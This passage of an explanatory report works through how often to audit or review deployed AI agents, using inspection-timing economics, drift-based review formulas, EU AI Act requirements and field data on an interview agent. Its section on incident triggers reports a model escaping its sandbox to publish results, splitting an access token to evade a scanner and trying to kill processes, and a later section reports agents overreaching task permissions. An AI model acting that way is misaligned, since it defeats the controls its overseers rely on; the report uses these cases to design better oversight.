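or 0.31 a year. That is one inspection every 3.2 years on average, fewer than half as many as fixed dates require.

Fixed dates cost more because they provide too much incentive most of the time. Just after an inspection, the left side is 0.22, which is exactly enough for full effort, but it climbs to 1 as the next date approaches. Under the constant rate, it stays at 0.22. Varas and colleagues prove that the constant rate is the cheapest policy that keeps the firm at full effort if the overseer inspects only to provide incentives. The proof requires the overseer to discount the future at a rate below *r* + λ. A more impatient overseer prefers fixed dates because they delay the expense.

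A temporary drop in the inspection rate breaks the condition. Suppose the overseer announces six months without inspections, followed by a return to the constant rate. At the start of the break, the left side is 0.22 × e^(−0.55), or about 0.13. Cost and benefit are both proportional to effort in this model, so the firm stops trying altogether until the break is over, rather than just reducing its effort. Its incentive is already too weak before the break begins, because part of the incentive on any given day comes from inspections well in the future. Permanently halving the rate would have a similar effect, lowering the left side to 0.12.

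Here too, the condition is the same whether the last inspection found high or low quality, and however many good results came before it. The overseer also cannot use lighter inspection as a reward, because the firm pays nothing towards inspections and their frequency does not change its average income. The firm's income rises in proportion to its reputation, so frequent inspections only make that income more variable. In Wong's model, by contrast, monitoring can relax because the worker has more to lose by dismissal.

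### When the overseer also needs information

Inspections may also help the overseer make better decisions. A school regulator can steer pupils away from a school that has declined, and an airline can ground an aircraft with a cracked part. Varas and colleagues model this with an overseer's payoff that curves upwards as reputation moves towards either extreme, so knowing the truth is worth more than having an average guess.

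Another inspection has no value just after the last one. Its value rises quickly as the last result goes out of date, then levels off. A random inspection may come the day after the last one, when there is almost nothing to learn. If incentives are not a concern, the best policy is therefore to inspect at fixed intervals, based on the cost of an inspection and how quickly old results lose their value.

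When both purposes matter, the best policy can combine the two kinds of timing. After each inspection, the overseer makes no inspections for a quiet period. When that period ends, it either inspects at once, with some probability, or inspects at the constant rate *m* from then on. The probability of inspecting at once must be just high enough to keep the firm honest at the start of the quiet period. With the numbers above and a quiet period of six months, it is about 21%. A regulator with many firms could inspect 21 of every 100 firms as soon as their six months end and move the other 79 to a pool from which it picks at random, regardless of how long a firm has been there.

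The quiet period exists because the overseer would learn little from an immediate second look. It resembles a brief taper, but it is not a reward, since a firm with a bad result gets one too, though its length may differ.

Fixed inspection dates work best when inspections take few resources, because the overseer then wants to inspect so often for information that the firm already has enough incentive to maintain quality. Random timing works best when maintaining quality takes a lot of effort from the firm, when inspections take a lot of the overseer's resources, or when quality changes quickly. In the extreme case, where today's quality is unrelated to yesterday's, a firm could prepare just before an announced inspection and relax the day after. Reading or skipping a single refund request is close to that extreme, but the state of a contractor's training programme is not.

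Regulators use both unpredictable and scheduled inspections. Restaurant hygiene inspections in the United States are usually unannounced, whereas aviation rules require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Varas and colleagues acknowledge that in most real systems the inspection rate changes over time, so few match the pure constant-rate case. They also cite a field experiment by Levine and colleagues, in which companies that the US workplace-safety regulator picked at random for inspection had 9.4% fewer injuries than companies it did not inspect. The experiment is good evidence that inspections work, but it did not compare random inspections with scheduled ones.

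### Jobs that end in a breakdown or a breakthrough

Random timing works better partly because the firm can improve just before an announced visit. Such last-minute effort would not help if past idling always left evidence, as it might if the overseer kept complete logs, and a worker who failed an inspection lost the job. Whether random or announced inspections work better would then depend on whether idling makes the job end earlier or later.

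If a guard at a chemical plant idles, an accident that would end the job becomes more likely. An idle guard has little fear of a distant inspection because they expect to be gone by then, but the overseer must budget for it because an honest guard is expected to still be there. Early inspections therefore deter more for their cost. For a researcher looking for a new drug, late inspections do, because hard work leads to a discovery that ends the project. An honest researcher may finish before the inspection date and save the overseer the expense, while an idle one will still be there to be inspected.

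Let *B* be the rate at which idling causes breakdowns and *G* the rate at which work produces breakthroughs. An inspection at time *T* has a cost proportional to e^(−(*r* + *G*)*T*) and a deterrent effect proportional to e^(−(*r* + *B*)*T*). If *B* is greater than *G*, deterrence is a convex function of cost, so a mixture of very early and very late inspections deters idling more than an inspection at a fixed date with the same expected cost. But the overseer can't inspect only at once or much later, because a worker who escaped the early inspection would know it was safe to idle. Only random inspections at a constant rate deter idling at every moment at the lowest cost. If *G* is greater than *B*, the function is concave and inspections at regular intervals cost least. If *B* and *G* are equal, random and regular inspections cost the same.

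The difference in cost can be large. For a worker to whom idling for as long as the job lasts is worth twice as much as working, the cheapest random policy costs 17% less than the cheapest regular one if *r* + *B* is twice *r* + *G*, and 50% more if *r* + *B* is half of *r* + *G*.

The case for regular intervals is stronger when inspections sometimes miss idling, because a second inspection soon after the first would probably have the same result. Regular intervals are then best even for some jobs like the guard's. Where randomness is still worthwhile, random inspections start only after a period without any.

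Refund handling is closer to the guard's work than to the researcher's, because its purpose is to prevent losses. But one bad refund rarely ends a contract, so the effect on timing would be weak. The argument applies more strongly to an agent that guards a payment system against fraud, or to one that searches for new compounds, where it favours regular reviews.

### Lighter auditing as a reward

Incentive theory also offers a reason to relax auditing as a good record builds up. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Harrington (1988) tried to explain why American firms mostly complied with pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small or absent. In his model, the regulator inspects one group of firms rarely and a second, the target group, often and with heavier fines. A firm caught in violation moves to the target group, and a firm there that passes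 an inspection may move back. A violation therefore brings closer scrutiny later as well as any immediate fine, an effect known as enforcement leverage.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, sets out the equations and looks for cheaper inspection schemes. Suppose that complying costs a firm $1 a month, that the largest possible fine is $20, and that firms value money a month from now 1% less than money today. A uniform inspection rate must then be at least 5%, as in the contractor's case, because a lower rate deters nobody. The table applies Friesen's equations to a regulator who accepts either each firm complying half the time or half the firms complying all the time.

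| Scheme | Monthly inspection rate, light group | Monthly inspection rate, target group | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups of equal size | 0 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Harrington: record decides moves in both directions | 0.6% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Friesen: chance decides entry to the target group, record decides exit | 0 | 2.9% | 1.4% |

Under Harrington's scheme, a firm in the target group faces an expected fine of only 72 cents (a 3.6% chance of a $20 fine). It still complies because a clean inspection gives it a 17% chance of returning to the light group, where violations carry no fine. Friesen's scheme saves more inspections by moving firms into the target group at random. The regulator then doesn't need to inspect the light group, and firms in the target group leave it after their first clean inspection.

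Both schemes reward compliance with a period of tolerated violation, much as the reward in Wong's trial-period model is idleness after tenure. An overseer who wants no violations cannot offer this reward. Friesen shows that using two groups has no advantage over a uniform inspection rate when the goal is full compliance. A firm that always complies bears the same cost in either group, so the threat of being moved to the target group gives it no extra reason to comply, and the regulator must inspect the light group at 5% too. *Targeting Enforcement* also reports that others have criticized Harrington's scheme because identical firms end up controlling pollution by different amounts, which raises the total cost of control, and because the results may not hold when the regulator does not know the firms' costs.

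Record-based auditing works better if heavy auditing is unpleasant even for those who comply. If the contractor loses $20 worth of time sitting through a spell of heavy auditing, being caught in a violation costs it $39 instead of $19, and the audit rate needed to deter violations falls from 5% to 2.5%. Varas and colleagues suggest that such burdens may explain why the Netherlands gives compliant firms "inspection holidays" and why Britain has inspected its best schools every five years and its worst every two. The 2.5% rate is still constant, though. It applies from the day the contractor enters the light group and does not fall as the clean record grows.

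The threat of losing money can replace monitoring altogether for a time. In *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts*, Chen, Sun and Xiao (2020) consider a worker who can make accidents less frequent but not eliminate them. The overseer can watch the worker, which guarantees effort at a cost, or promise later pay and reduce the promised amount after each accident. If idling saves the worker *b* a year and adds Δ accidents a year, a reduction of *b*/Δ per accident is just enough to make effort worthwhile. For example, if idling saves the worker $10,000 a year and adds two accidents a year, the required reduction is $5,000 per accident.

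The promise grows as long as there are no accidents, and above a certain level the overseer begins to pay it out. Once the promise falls below $5,000, the worker no longer has enough to lose, and the overseer starts to monitor. If two accidents in quick succession cut a promise of $14,500 to $4,500, and the promise then grows at 10% a year, monitoring lasts about a year. Further accidents during that time have no effect. These figures assume that both sides discount the future equally. If the overseer is more patient than the worker, it may be best to start monitoring while the promise is still above $5,000, and if monitoring is cheap enough, Chen and colleagues find that the overseer should monitor all the time.

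This schedule reduces monitoring after a good run and stops it for a worker who has been promised a lot. As in Wong's model, it does so because the worker has more to lose, and a good record is not evidence of character. Other contracts of this kind need not reduce monitoring steadily. In *Optimal Dynamic Contracts Moral Hazard and Costly Monitoring*, the best intensity of monitoring can rise over one range of past performance and fall over another.

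The evidence for enforcement leverage is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), laboratory participants moved between two inspection groups, as in Harrington's model. Compliance changed less sharply than that model predicts, and a simple model of imperfectly rational choice accounted for the difference. High compliance among real firms doesn't establish that leverage is the cause, because other theories predict it too. In *Regulatory Dealing*, for example, the regulator overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

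### Penalties and promises

Each of these schedules depends on a penalty. Varas and colleagues rely on damage to reputation, Harrington on limited fines and a change of group, and Chen and colleagues on the loss of promised pay. If fines were unlimited, timing would hardly matter. For example, a $1,999 penalty would deter the contractor with one audit every two weeks. In the model of Varas and colleagues, limited fines weaken the case for randomness because they supply some of the incentive and leave the overseer freer to time inspections to gather information.

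Audits achieve much less when violations have no consequences. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced a state's violation rate by about two-thirds on average over the following year, once they counted its effect on other firms' view of the regulator. An additional inspection had a small effect by comparison, and they detected no effect from sanctions other than fines. An overseer that doesn't penalize the violations its audits find may gain more by enforcing the existing penalty than by auditing more often.

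The overseer can also reward those who pass. *Dynamic contracts with random monitoring* (Barbos, 2019) studies a monitored party with many independent tasks, a position close to the contractor's. Under the best contract, the party sometimes gets better terms after passing an audit than without one, and this reward shrinks as time passes and the party becomes richer. Rewards can be an expensive substitute for audits, though. If the shop paid the contractor $20 for each audit passed, it could halve its audits from 50 to 25 a week, but it would save only $50 on audits while paying out $500 in rewards.

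All these results also assume that the overseer keeps to the announced schedule, which is hard to do when deterrence works. A contractor who reads every request passes every audit, so the shop spends $100 a week and finds nothing. An overseer who decides each week whether audits are worth the money will stop, and a contractor who foresees this will start to skip requests. A constant rate therefore needs protection from the overseer's short-term judgement, such as a rule or law that fixes the rate. Varas and colleagues point out that an overseer with many monitored parties can commit to inspecting a certain fraction of them in every period. Where a schedule depends on chance, Chen and colleagues suggest drawing lots with a number that both sides can see, such as the last two digits of a stock market index. For audits, the draw would have to come after the work.

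It is hard to say what *g* and *P* are for an AI agent. If an agent gains from a violation and nothing that follows an audit matters to it, *P* is zero and the formula gives an audit rate of 100%. Audits then work only by blocking or reversing each violation, and choosing them at random does not deter the agent. Experiments are needed to find out whether current AI agents respond to the prospect of an audit as the contractor does.

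## The case for reviews timed by drift and by changes to the system

An overseer has a reason to keep auditing an agent even if audits don't affect its behavior. Findings from March may no longer be true in June, because the customers, the shop's policies and the vendor's software may all have changed. The faster findings go out of date, the more frequent reviews should be.

Engineers have long faced this problem with machines. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) cites a family of maintenance models in which a machine fails at a random time and only an inspection reveals the failure. Accounting researchers have used similar models to decide when to audit. In all of these models, neither the machine nor the accounts react to the inspector, so inspections only provide information.

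### The best interval

Suppose reviewers score how lenient the refund agent is with doubtful claims, and the overseer uses the latest score to decide which refunds need a person's approval. Between reviews, the agent's true leniency follows a random walk: each week it moves up or down by a random amount with variance *q*, independent of earlier moves. Because the variances of independent moves add up, if a review measures leniency exactly, the overseer's uncertainty about it has variance zero on that day and *qt* after *t* weeks.

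Let *c* be the cost of a review and *w* the weekly cost of each unit of variance. With a review every *T* weeks, the variance climbs from zero to *qT* and averages *qT*/2, so the average cost per week is

*wqT*/2 + *c*/*T*.

The first term grows with the interval because the overseer relies on older knowledge. The second term shrinks because each review serves for longer. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

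*T* = √(2*c*/(*wq*)).

Suppose the score typically moves by 0.1 points a week, which makes *q* 0.01, and a review costs $500, the price of 250 quick audits. If the overseer's figure is wrong by 0.1 points, people check the wrong refunds and the shop loses $100 a week. The loss grows with the square of the error, so *w* is $10,000. The best interval is √10, or about 3.2 weeks, and the total cost is $316 a week, half for reviews and half from decisions based on outdated information. If *q* were a quarter as large, the best interval would double to 6.3 weeks. At the original rate of drift, the scheduled plan in the earlier table, with 400 audits every four weeks, would have the best interval for its reviews, which cost $800 each.

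The overseer needs only a rough estimate of the drift. An overseer who estimates it at a quarter of its true value will review every 6.3 weeks instead of every 3.2, at a cost of $395 a week, which is 25% more than necessary. But underestimating the drift by a factor of 100 makes the interval ten times too long and the cost five times as high as necessary.

The formula also assumes that the overseer acts on the results. If the shop would run the agent the same way whatever the score, *w* is zero and no review is worth doing.

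### Shorter intervals for a new agent

Real reviews are imprecise, and at launch the overseer knows very little. These two facts bring back some of the taper. Let *s* be the variance of a review's error. If the variance of the overseer's uncertainty is *V* before the review, then with normally distributed errors it is

*Vs*/(*V* + *s*)

afterwards. For a regular schedule, the average weekly cost becomes

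*w*√(*q*²*T*² + 4*qsT*)/2 + *c*/*T*,

which reduces to the earlier formula when *s* is zero.

If the typical review error is 0.2 points, so that *s* is 0.04, and the other figures stay the same, the best regular interval becomes 18 days, and the variance reaches about 0.047 by the time each review is due. Reviewing at the same threshold also works for a new agent. If the variance at launch is 1, an immediate review reduces it to 0.038. Drift raises it to 0.047 six days later, when the overseer reviews again, and after that, reviews come every 18 days.

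When reviews are less precise, more of them are needed at the start. If a review is typically off by 0.3 points, the cheapest plan starts with two reviews back to back, adds a third about nine days later, and then has one every 15 days.

In both plans the intervals lengthen at first and then level off, because each week adds the same amount of uncertainty however many reviews came before. Without drift, the overseer's knowledge would never go out of date, so all the reviewing would be done at launch. The steady interval serves the same purpose as the audit floor in a taper. Unlike tapers that follow the agent's record, this schedule doesn't depend on what the reviews find, so an overseer who knows *q* and *s* could set every review date on the first day.

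### Expiry dates for test results

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proposes a simpler rule for one property of an AI system, its calibration. A system is well calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases in which it reports 90% confidence. This would matter to an overseer who audits only the refunds about which the agent is unsure. Wang assumes that a system's average calibration error changes by at most λ per unit of time. A test that measured the error to within δ then expires after

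δ/λ,

which Wang calls the verification half-life. For medical AI, Wang sets the tolerance δ at 0.02 and the drift at 0.01 a month, so a test lasts two months. For financial trading, a tolerance of 0.01 and a drift of 0.1 a week give a tenth of a week, or 17 hours. The corresponding figures for autonomous driving and content moderation are 15 days and six months.

Wang assumed these drift rates rather than measured them, so the examples illustrate the formula but are not evidence about how often a hospital should retest. The name is also misleading, because nothing halves. λ is an upper limit on the drift rate, so after a time of δ/λ the calibration error could have moved by the full tolerance, but it may hardly have moved.

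Unlike the random-walk formula, the rule leaves out costs, so it gives the age at which a result stops being reliable but not whether a new test is worth the money. It also assumes that drift can continue in one direction at full speed, so an overseer who accepts twice the error can wait twice as long before retesting. The wait would be four times as long in a random walk, because the moves partly cancel.

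The number of test cases needed rises steeply as the tolerance gets stricter. Under Wang's other assumptions, each medical test needs about 6,250 cases with known answers, or roughly 3,100 a month. Halving the tolerance would require testing twice as often, with eight times as many cases per test.

### Reviews after a change

Drift adds a little uncertainty every week, while an update can add a lot at once. In the example with the 18-day interval, a small change to the instructions might add 0.01 to the variance, as much as a week of drift, so the next review should come a week earlier. A new model version that could shift the agent's leniency by half a point in either direction would add 0.25. A change that large in effect restarts the taper, so the overseer should review immediately and again about eight days later, then return to the 18-day interval. If the overseer knows that an update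 is due within days, it should postpone any scheduled review until afterwards, since otherwise it pays $500 to review a version that is about to be replaced.

New permissions can matter even when the agent behaves exactly as before, because they increase the harm that can come from not knowing how it behaves. If the shop raises the refund limit from $50 to $500 and *w* rises tenfold, the best interval between exact reviews falls from 3.2 weeks to one and stays there. A new tool can increase both the uncertainty about the agent's behavior and the harm it could do. For example, an agent newly allowed to change customers' addresses has no record at that task, and a mistake could send goods to a thief.

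An incident is a third kind of trigger. A failure that the overseer had thought very unlikely suggests that the overseer misjudged the agent, or that the agent has changed more than expected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a review that began this way. The company had allowed limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them to the public code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results.

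In another case, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password for software, and stopped the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. It told the user it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour, and controls that check one action at a time can miss it because each step may look acceptable.

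OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user has reviewed what happened. OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out.

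OpenAI then restored limited access. It reported on 20 July 2026, several weeks later, that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. This is a developer's account of its own system, and it does not give the number of cases replayed or the length of the pause. A replay also mainly tests failures the developer already knows about, and OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action when replayed.

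A fixed schedule would not have put this review on the right day. OpenAI could act when it did because the first deployment was small and someone was watching it. OpenAI made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. This fits the result of the calculation, which is that checking should be close after a large change and then return to a lighter level.

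Triggers fail when nobody notices the change, for example when a vendor alters a model without renaming it. An overseer who relies on triggers therefore still needs to set a maximum time between reviews.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act combines a triggered review with continuing monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that interviews job candidates would normally qualify, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but a shop's refund agent probably would not. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

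Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the current user keeps using the system. Under Recital 128, this covers changes that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and changes in the system's intended purpose. A new model version could therefore require a new assessment, but not every update will. For systems that keep learning in use, changes in performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

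Post-market monitoring covers slower changes. The provider collects and reviews experience from the system's use to see whether it needs immediate correction. Chapter IX of the Act requires a written plan for this monitoring, and Article 72 adds that it must, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Neither sets an interval between reviews, which the interval formula is meant to determine. A provider could comply with the rules on timing by reviewing monthly or quarterly, provided that it can justify its plan.

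In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment moved the start dates of the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Some providers may have to monitor their high-risk AI systems before the main requirements for those systems apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems under certain EU product-safety laws. This is probably because the Commission's original proposal, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on it, delayed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the monitoring duties are in Chapter IX. Until the main requirements apply, a new assessment after a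 substantial modification has less practical force, because it checks the system against them.

### Reviews on known dates

People can prepare for a review if they know when it is coming. A contractor might brief its staff the week before, and a development team might hold back a risky update until the day after. A review triggered by changes to the system would catch that update. The briefing would help the contractor little if the reviewers drew past cases at random from the log.

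The overseer can also vary the dates at little cost. If the intervals have mean *T* and variance *v*, the average variance of the overseer's uncertainty under exact reviews is *q*(*T*² + *v*)/(2*T*). Moving each interval in the $316 example up or down by a random amount of up to a week adds only about $5 a week. Constant hazard is a much more expensive way to gather information, costing $447 a week even at its best rate, 41% more than fixed intervals. With the small variation, however, the contractor still knows that no review will come in the first two weeks after the last one.

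Known dates can be an advantage, because they make it obvious when the overseer neglects its duty. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), the published version of the Wagner and Knoepfle paper (Wagner now publishes as Achim), opens with the Boeing 737 MAX. From the early 2000s, the US aviation regulator trusted manufacturers to certify more and more of their own work, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed them largely on inadequate oversight.

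In Achim and Knoepfle's model, a monitored party can fall out of compliance even when it does its best, and only that party sees when this happens. It reports its state to an overseer, who can inspect at a cost and impose fines up to a limit. If the party always reports truthfully, the overseer already knows what each inspection will show and is tempted to stop inspecting.

The best arrangement for an overseer who cannot commit in advance has two phases. While the party it oversees reports compliance, that party pays nothing and the overseer inspects at regular intervals. When the party reports a lapse, inspections stop, and it pays a lump sum followed by a steady fine until it complies again. The lump sum rises with the time since the last inspection or the party's last return to compliance. A party that delays its report, hoping to fix the problem before the next inspection, therefore risks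 a larger lump sum.

Suppose a contractor spends $100,000 a year keeping its staff properly trained. Once a year on average, something such as a wave of departures puts the training in doubt, and with full effort the staff are still properly trained nine times in ten. The most the contractor can lose is $2 million, and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. Achim and Knoepfle's equations then give an inspection every 20 months, as long as the contractor stays compliant. The lump sum is zero just after an inspection and rises to about $580,000 just before the next.

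When inspection dates are predictable, the contractor notices at once if the overseer skips an inspection. In the model, the contractor then ends the relationship, and the overseer is worse off than if it had inspected. If the dates were random, the contractor could not tell a skipped inspection from a long gap that arose by chance. Achim and Knoepfle prove that random timing therefore does not benefit an overseer who cannot commit to future inspections. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that this may help explain why aircraft checks follow fixed intervals. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz attribute the fixed intervals to the value of the information that checks provide.

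An overseer who can commit to an inspection policy does better with random inspections. In the contractor example, an average of one inspection per 6.4 years of compliance would be enough. Achim and Knoepfle suggest making the commitment credible by having one body schedule inspections and another carry them out. In German banking supervision, for instance, the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank performs them. A company could let its risk department set the audit rate and charge the reviewers' time to the department that runs the agent.

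Fixed dates also work only if compliance tends to last. If the state of the contractor's training changed every few days, the contractor could neglect it for months and still have a good chance of passing inspection. Achim and Knoepfle show that as such changes become very frequent, the interval between fixed inspections shrinks towards zero and their cost grows without limit, while the random schedule becomes cheaper.

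The fines in this scheme require a party with something to lose, which may be the AI agent's vendor even if it is not the agent itself. A contract could set a lower fine for a fault or unannounced model change that the vendor reports promptly than for one the overseer discovers. The vendor's report would trigger a review of a change the overseer might otherwise have missed.

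## How the behaviour of deployed agents changes over time

The formula for the interval between reviews depends on a drift rate, which the refund example assumed. The best measurements of drift come from micro1, where reviewers followed one agent through five months and three updates. Most experiments cover only a single session of minutes or hours. One simulation projects a steep decline over hundreds of interactions, but it used no data from deployed agents.

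### Five months of Zara

Zhang and Esposito analysed reviewers' scores for 2,611 of the job interviews that Zara conducted between late March and late August 2026. The reviewers watched recordings in 14 batches, about two weeks apart, and filled in a checklist with nine headings, such as latency, frozen video and conversation structure. The average across the headings is an index of reliability. Reviewers also recorded critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound badly out of sync with the video, and gave each interview an overall score from 1 to 10.

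Zara was improving, but the raw scores hardly rose because a stricter reviewer took over about half of the scoring. The index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, measured against the spread of scores across individual recordings. Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took over about half of each batch. B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A.

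To separate them, Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

score = Zara's state in that batch + the reviewer's severity + noise.

Zara's state is the same for both reviewers within a batch, so the gap between their average scores measures the difference in their severity. Because A scored every batch, scores from the whole period can be put on A's scale. Between 9 May and 10 August, Zara's adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (figures are rounded).

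The method requires each reviewer's severity to stay constant, and it nearly did. Reviewer B was stricter than reviewer A in all nine batches that both scored, by 0.53 to 0.90. A's scores alone show an improvement of 0.124 a month, close to the 0.102 from the adjusted scores of all reviewers. Neither check would detect both reviewers becoming more lenient together, which would look the same in the scores as the agent improving.

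Over the whole period, the adjusted index rose by 0.53. The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, and the share with audio and video out of sync fell from 16% to almost none. Interruptions, pacing, coherence and freezes showed no trend. Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews to a peak of 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Some of these may have been failures of the recording system, because a candidate who reconnected during an interview could start a second recording that overwrote the first.

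Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is consistent with the ratings, though only some dissatisfied candidates complain. The mix of candidates also changed, as software roles grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May and fewer applicants came through referrals over the summer. Zhang and Esposito cannot rule out that this shift, rather than changes to the agent, explains part of the improvement, but the headings that improved are the ones micro1's engineers had worked on.

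### What changed at the updates

Zhang and Esposito compare the two batches after each update with the two before it. They also look at 23 April, when the vendor launched a new model that Zara did not use, to test whether the method finds changes where there should be none.

| Event | Change in index (standard deviations) | Change in critical failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April update | +0.20 | +4.7 |
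| 23 April vendor launch | +0.02 | +4.0 |
| 16 July update | 0.00 | −0.8 |
| 29 July update | +0.12 | −0.7 |

Each comparison uses only four batches, so the figures are rough estimates and do not prove that an update caused a change. The critical-failure figure for 23 April is also harder to interpret because two of its four batches belong to the comparison for the April update as well. Even so, the results after the updates clearly differed. The July updates did no visible harm, and the index did not change after the one on 16 July. After the April update, the index improved but critical failures became more common, so an overseer who reviewed only the average score would have approved it.

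Reviewers also scored versions of Zara that micro1 had not yet released. During May and June, the average overall mark for one version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 while the nine checklist scores barely changed, so the checklist did not cover whatever the reviewer disliked. The regression never reached production, but it is unclear from the records whether the reviews or the engineers' own tests stopped it.

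### Gradual drift or a few jumps

The largest shift in the index, a jump of 0.34, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last logged update, in April. That update may have taken time to show its full effect, someone may have changed a setting without logging it, the vendor may have altered the model, or the candidates may have been different. The data are insufficient to distinguish these explanations.

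To estimate the drift rate, Zhang and Esposito allowed the index to change by any amount at the three updates and measured how much it moved the rest of the time. The typical movement was 0.086 a week, a variance of about 0.0074. Under the random-walk model, if an overseer stopped reviewing, their uncertainty about the index would reach 0.20, the size of the largest change at an update, after about five weeks. Given the 95% interval for the drift rate, this could take anywhere from one to 21 weeks.

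Nearly all of the estimated drift comes from the jump in late May. The ratings cover about 16 weeks outside the intervals that contain an update, and one jump of 0.34 in 16 weeks contributes

0.34²/16 ≈ 0.0072

a week, almost the entire 0.0074. When Zhang and Esposito also let the index move freely in late May, their estimate of the remaining drift fell to zero. The data are too few to prove that nothing else moved, since the upper limit on the remaining drift is 0.151 a week, higher than the original estimate. Critical failures moved more gradually, by about 0.8 percentage points in a typical week without an update, and some of that remained after they removed the late-May jump, though it was no longer statistically significant.

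Jumps don't change the average cost in the interval formula if they come at random and are as likely to be up as down. In the refund example, a jump of half a point every 25 weeks on average gives the same weekly variance as the random walk (0.5²/25 = 0.01). The best fixed interval is therefore still 3.2 weeks, and the total cost is still $316 a week.

Under a random walk, however, an overseer finds a small change at every review, while with jumps the overseer finds a large change at about one review in eight and none at the rest. An alarm that went off at every jump would therefore save almost all of the cost, because the overseer could pay for one $500 review every 25 weeks, or $20 a week. No alarm could do this for a random walk, because there is no distinct change to trigger it. The alarm would have to respond to the agent's behaviour, because one that relied on micro1's change log would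 have missed the largest jump in Zara's record.

Jumps also change what the five-week figure means. If they occur once every 16 weeks on average, there is a 27% chance of at least one within five weeks. An overseer relying on a five-week-old review would then probably still be right, but if wrong, would be off by more than the effect of the April update. The frequency of jumps is even harder to estimate than the drift rate. One jump in 16 weeks is consistent, at 95% confidence, with average rates from one every three weeks to one every twelve years.

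Zhang and Esposito do not calculate the best review interval for Zara, because they do not know the full cost of a batch or what micro1 loses by acting on a wrong estimate. They estimate that with micro1's current reviews, held every two weeks, the uncertainty grows to about half the effect of the April update before the next review. But their drift rate of 0.086 a week gives a higher figure. Two weeks of drift come to √2 × 0.086, or 0.12, and the imprecision of the last review raises this to about 0.13, which is two-thirds of the update's effect of 0.20.

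The payroll also allows a rough check that works backwards from the review interval to the loss that would justify it. Reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight, part of which paid for reviews of unreleased versions. At that cost, a fortnight is the best interval under the formula if an error of 0.20 in the index costs micro1 about $9,700 a week, or between 11 and 30 cents per interview. If the loss were a quarter as large, a review every four weeks would be better.

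### Overreach within a task

Agents can also change their behaviour during a single task. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents exceed what a task permits when nobody is trying to trick them. They built 648 tasks with simulated tools, each with a permitted route that takes some effort and several tempting shortcuts. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it could also search a manager's mailbox for background. They counted four kinds of overreach: reading data the task does not call for, using prohibited tools, widening the task, and continuing after the work should have ended.

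Across 13 models, the more capable ones overreached more often. The six that completed at least 90% of their tasks overreached in 43% to 61% of their runs, while a model that completed only 27% had the lowest rate, 3%. Overreach was usually avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without it in 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed. Using a framework that plans before acting cut one model's rate from 61% to 8%, but its success rate among compliant runs fell from 94% to 23%. A sudden fall in violations can therefore mean that an agent is completing fewer tasks.

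Cao and colleagues ran the tasks four times to see whether the results were due to chance. Each model's overall rate varied little, with a standard deviation below two percentage points. For the three models that overreached most, a task that produced overreach at least once did so in about 85% of runs.

Although the title uses the word "drift", these results describe change within a single run, not ageing, because every run starts afresh. Agents tend to collect unnecessary data in the first half of a run, and to widen the task or use forbidden tools later. This order partly reflects the design of the test, which plants each temptation in the result of an earlier, permitted step. The rates don't show how often agents would do these things in ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if shortcuts occurred in at least two of eight trial runs.

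Repeatable overreach is relatively easy to detect by auditing. If an agent overreaches in 85% of runs on one kind of task, a single thorough audit of that task has about an 85% chance of finding it. Further audits add little until the agent or the task changes. This favours auditing every kind of task a few times at launch, and again after an update, over repeatedly sampling the most common one.

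### Whether agents stray as a session lengthens

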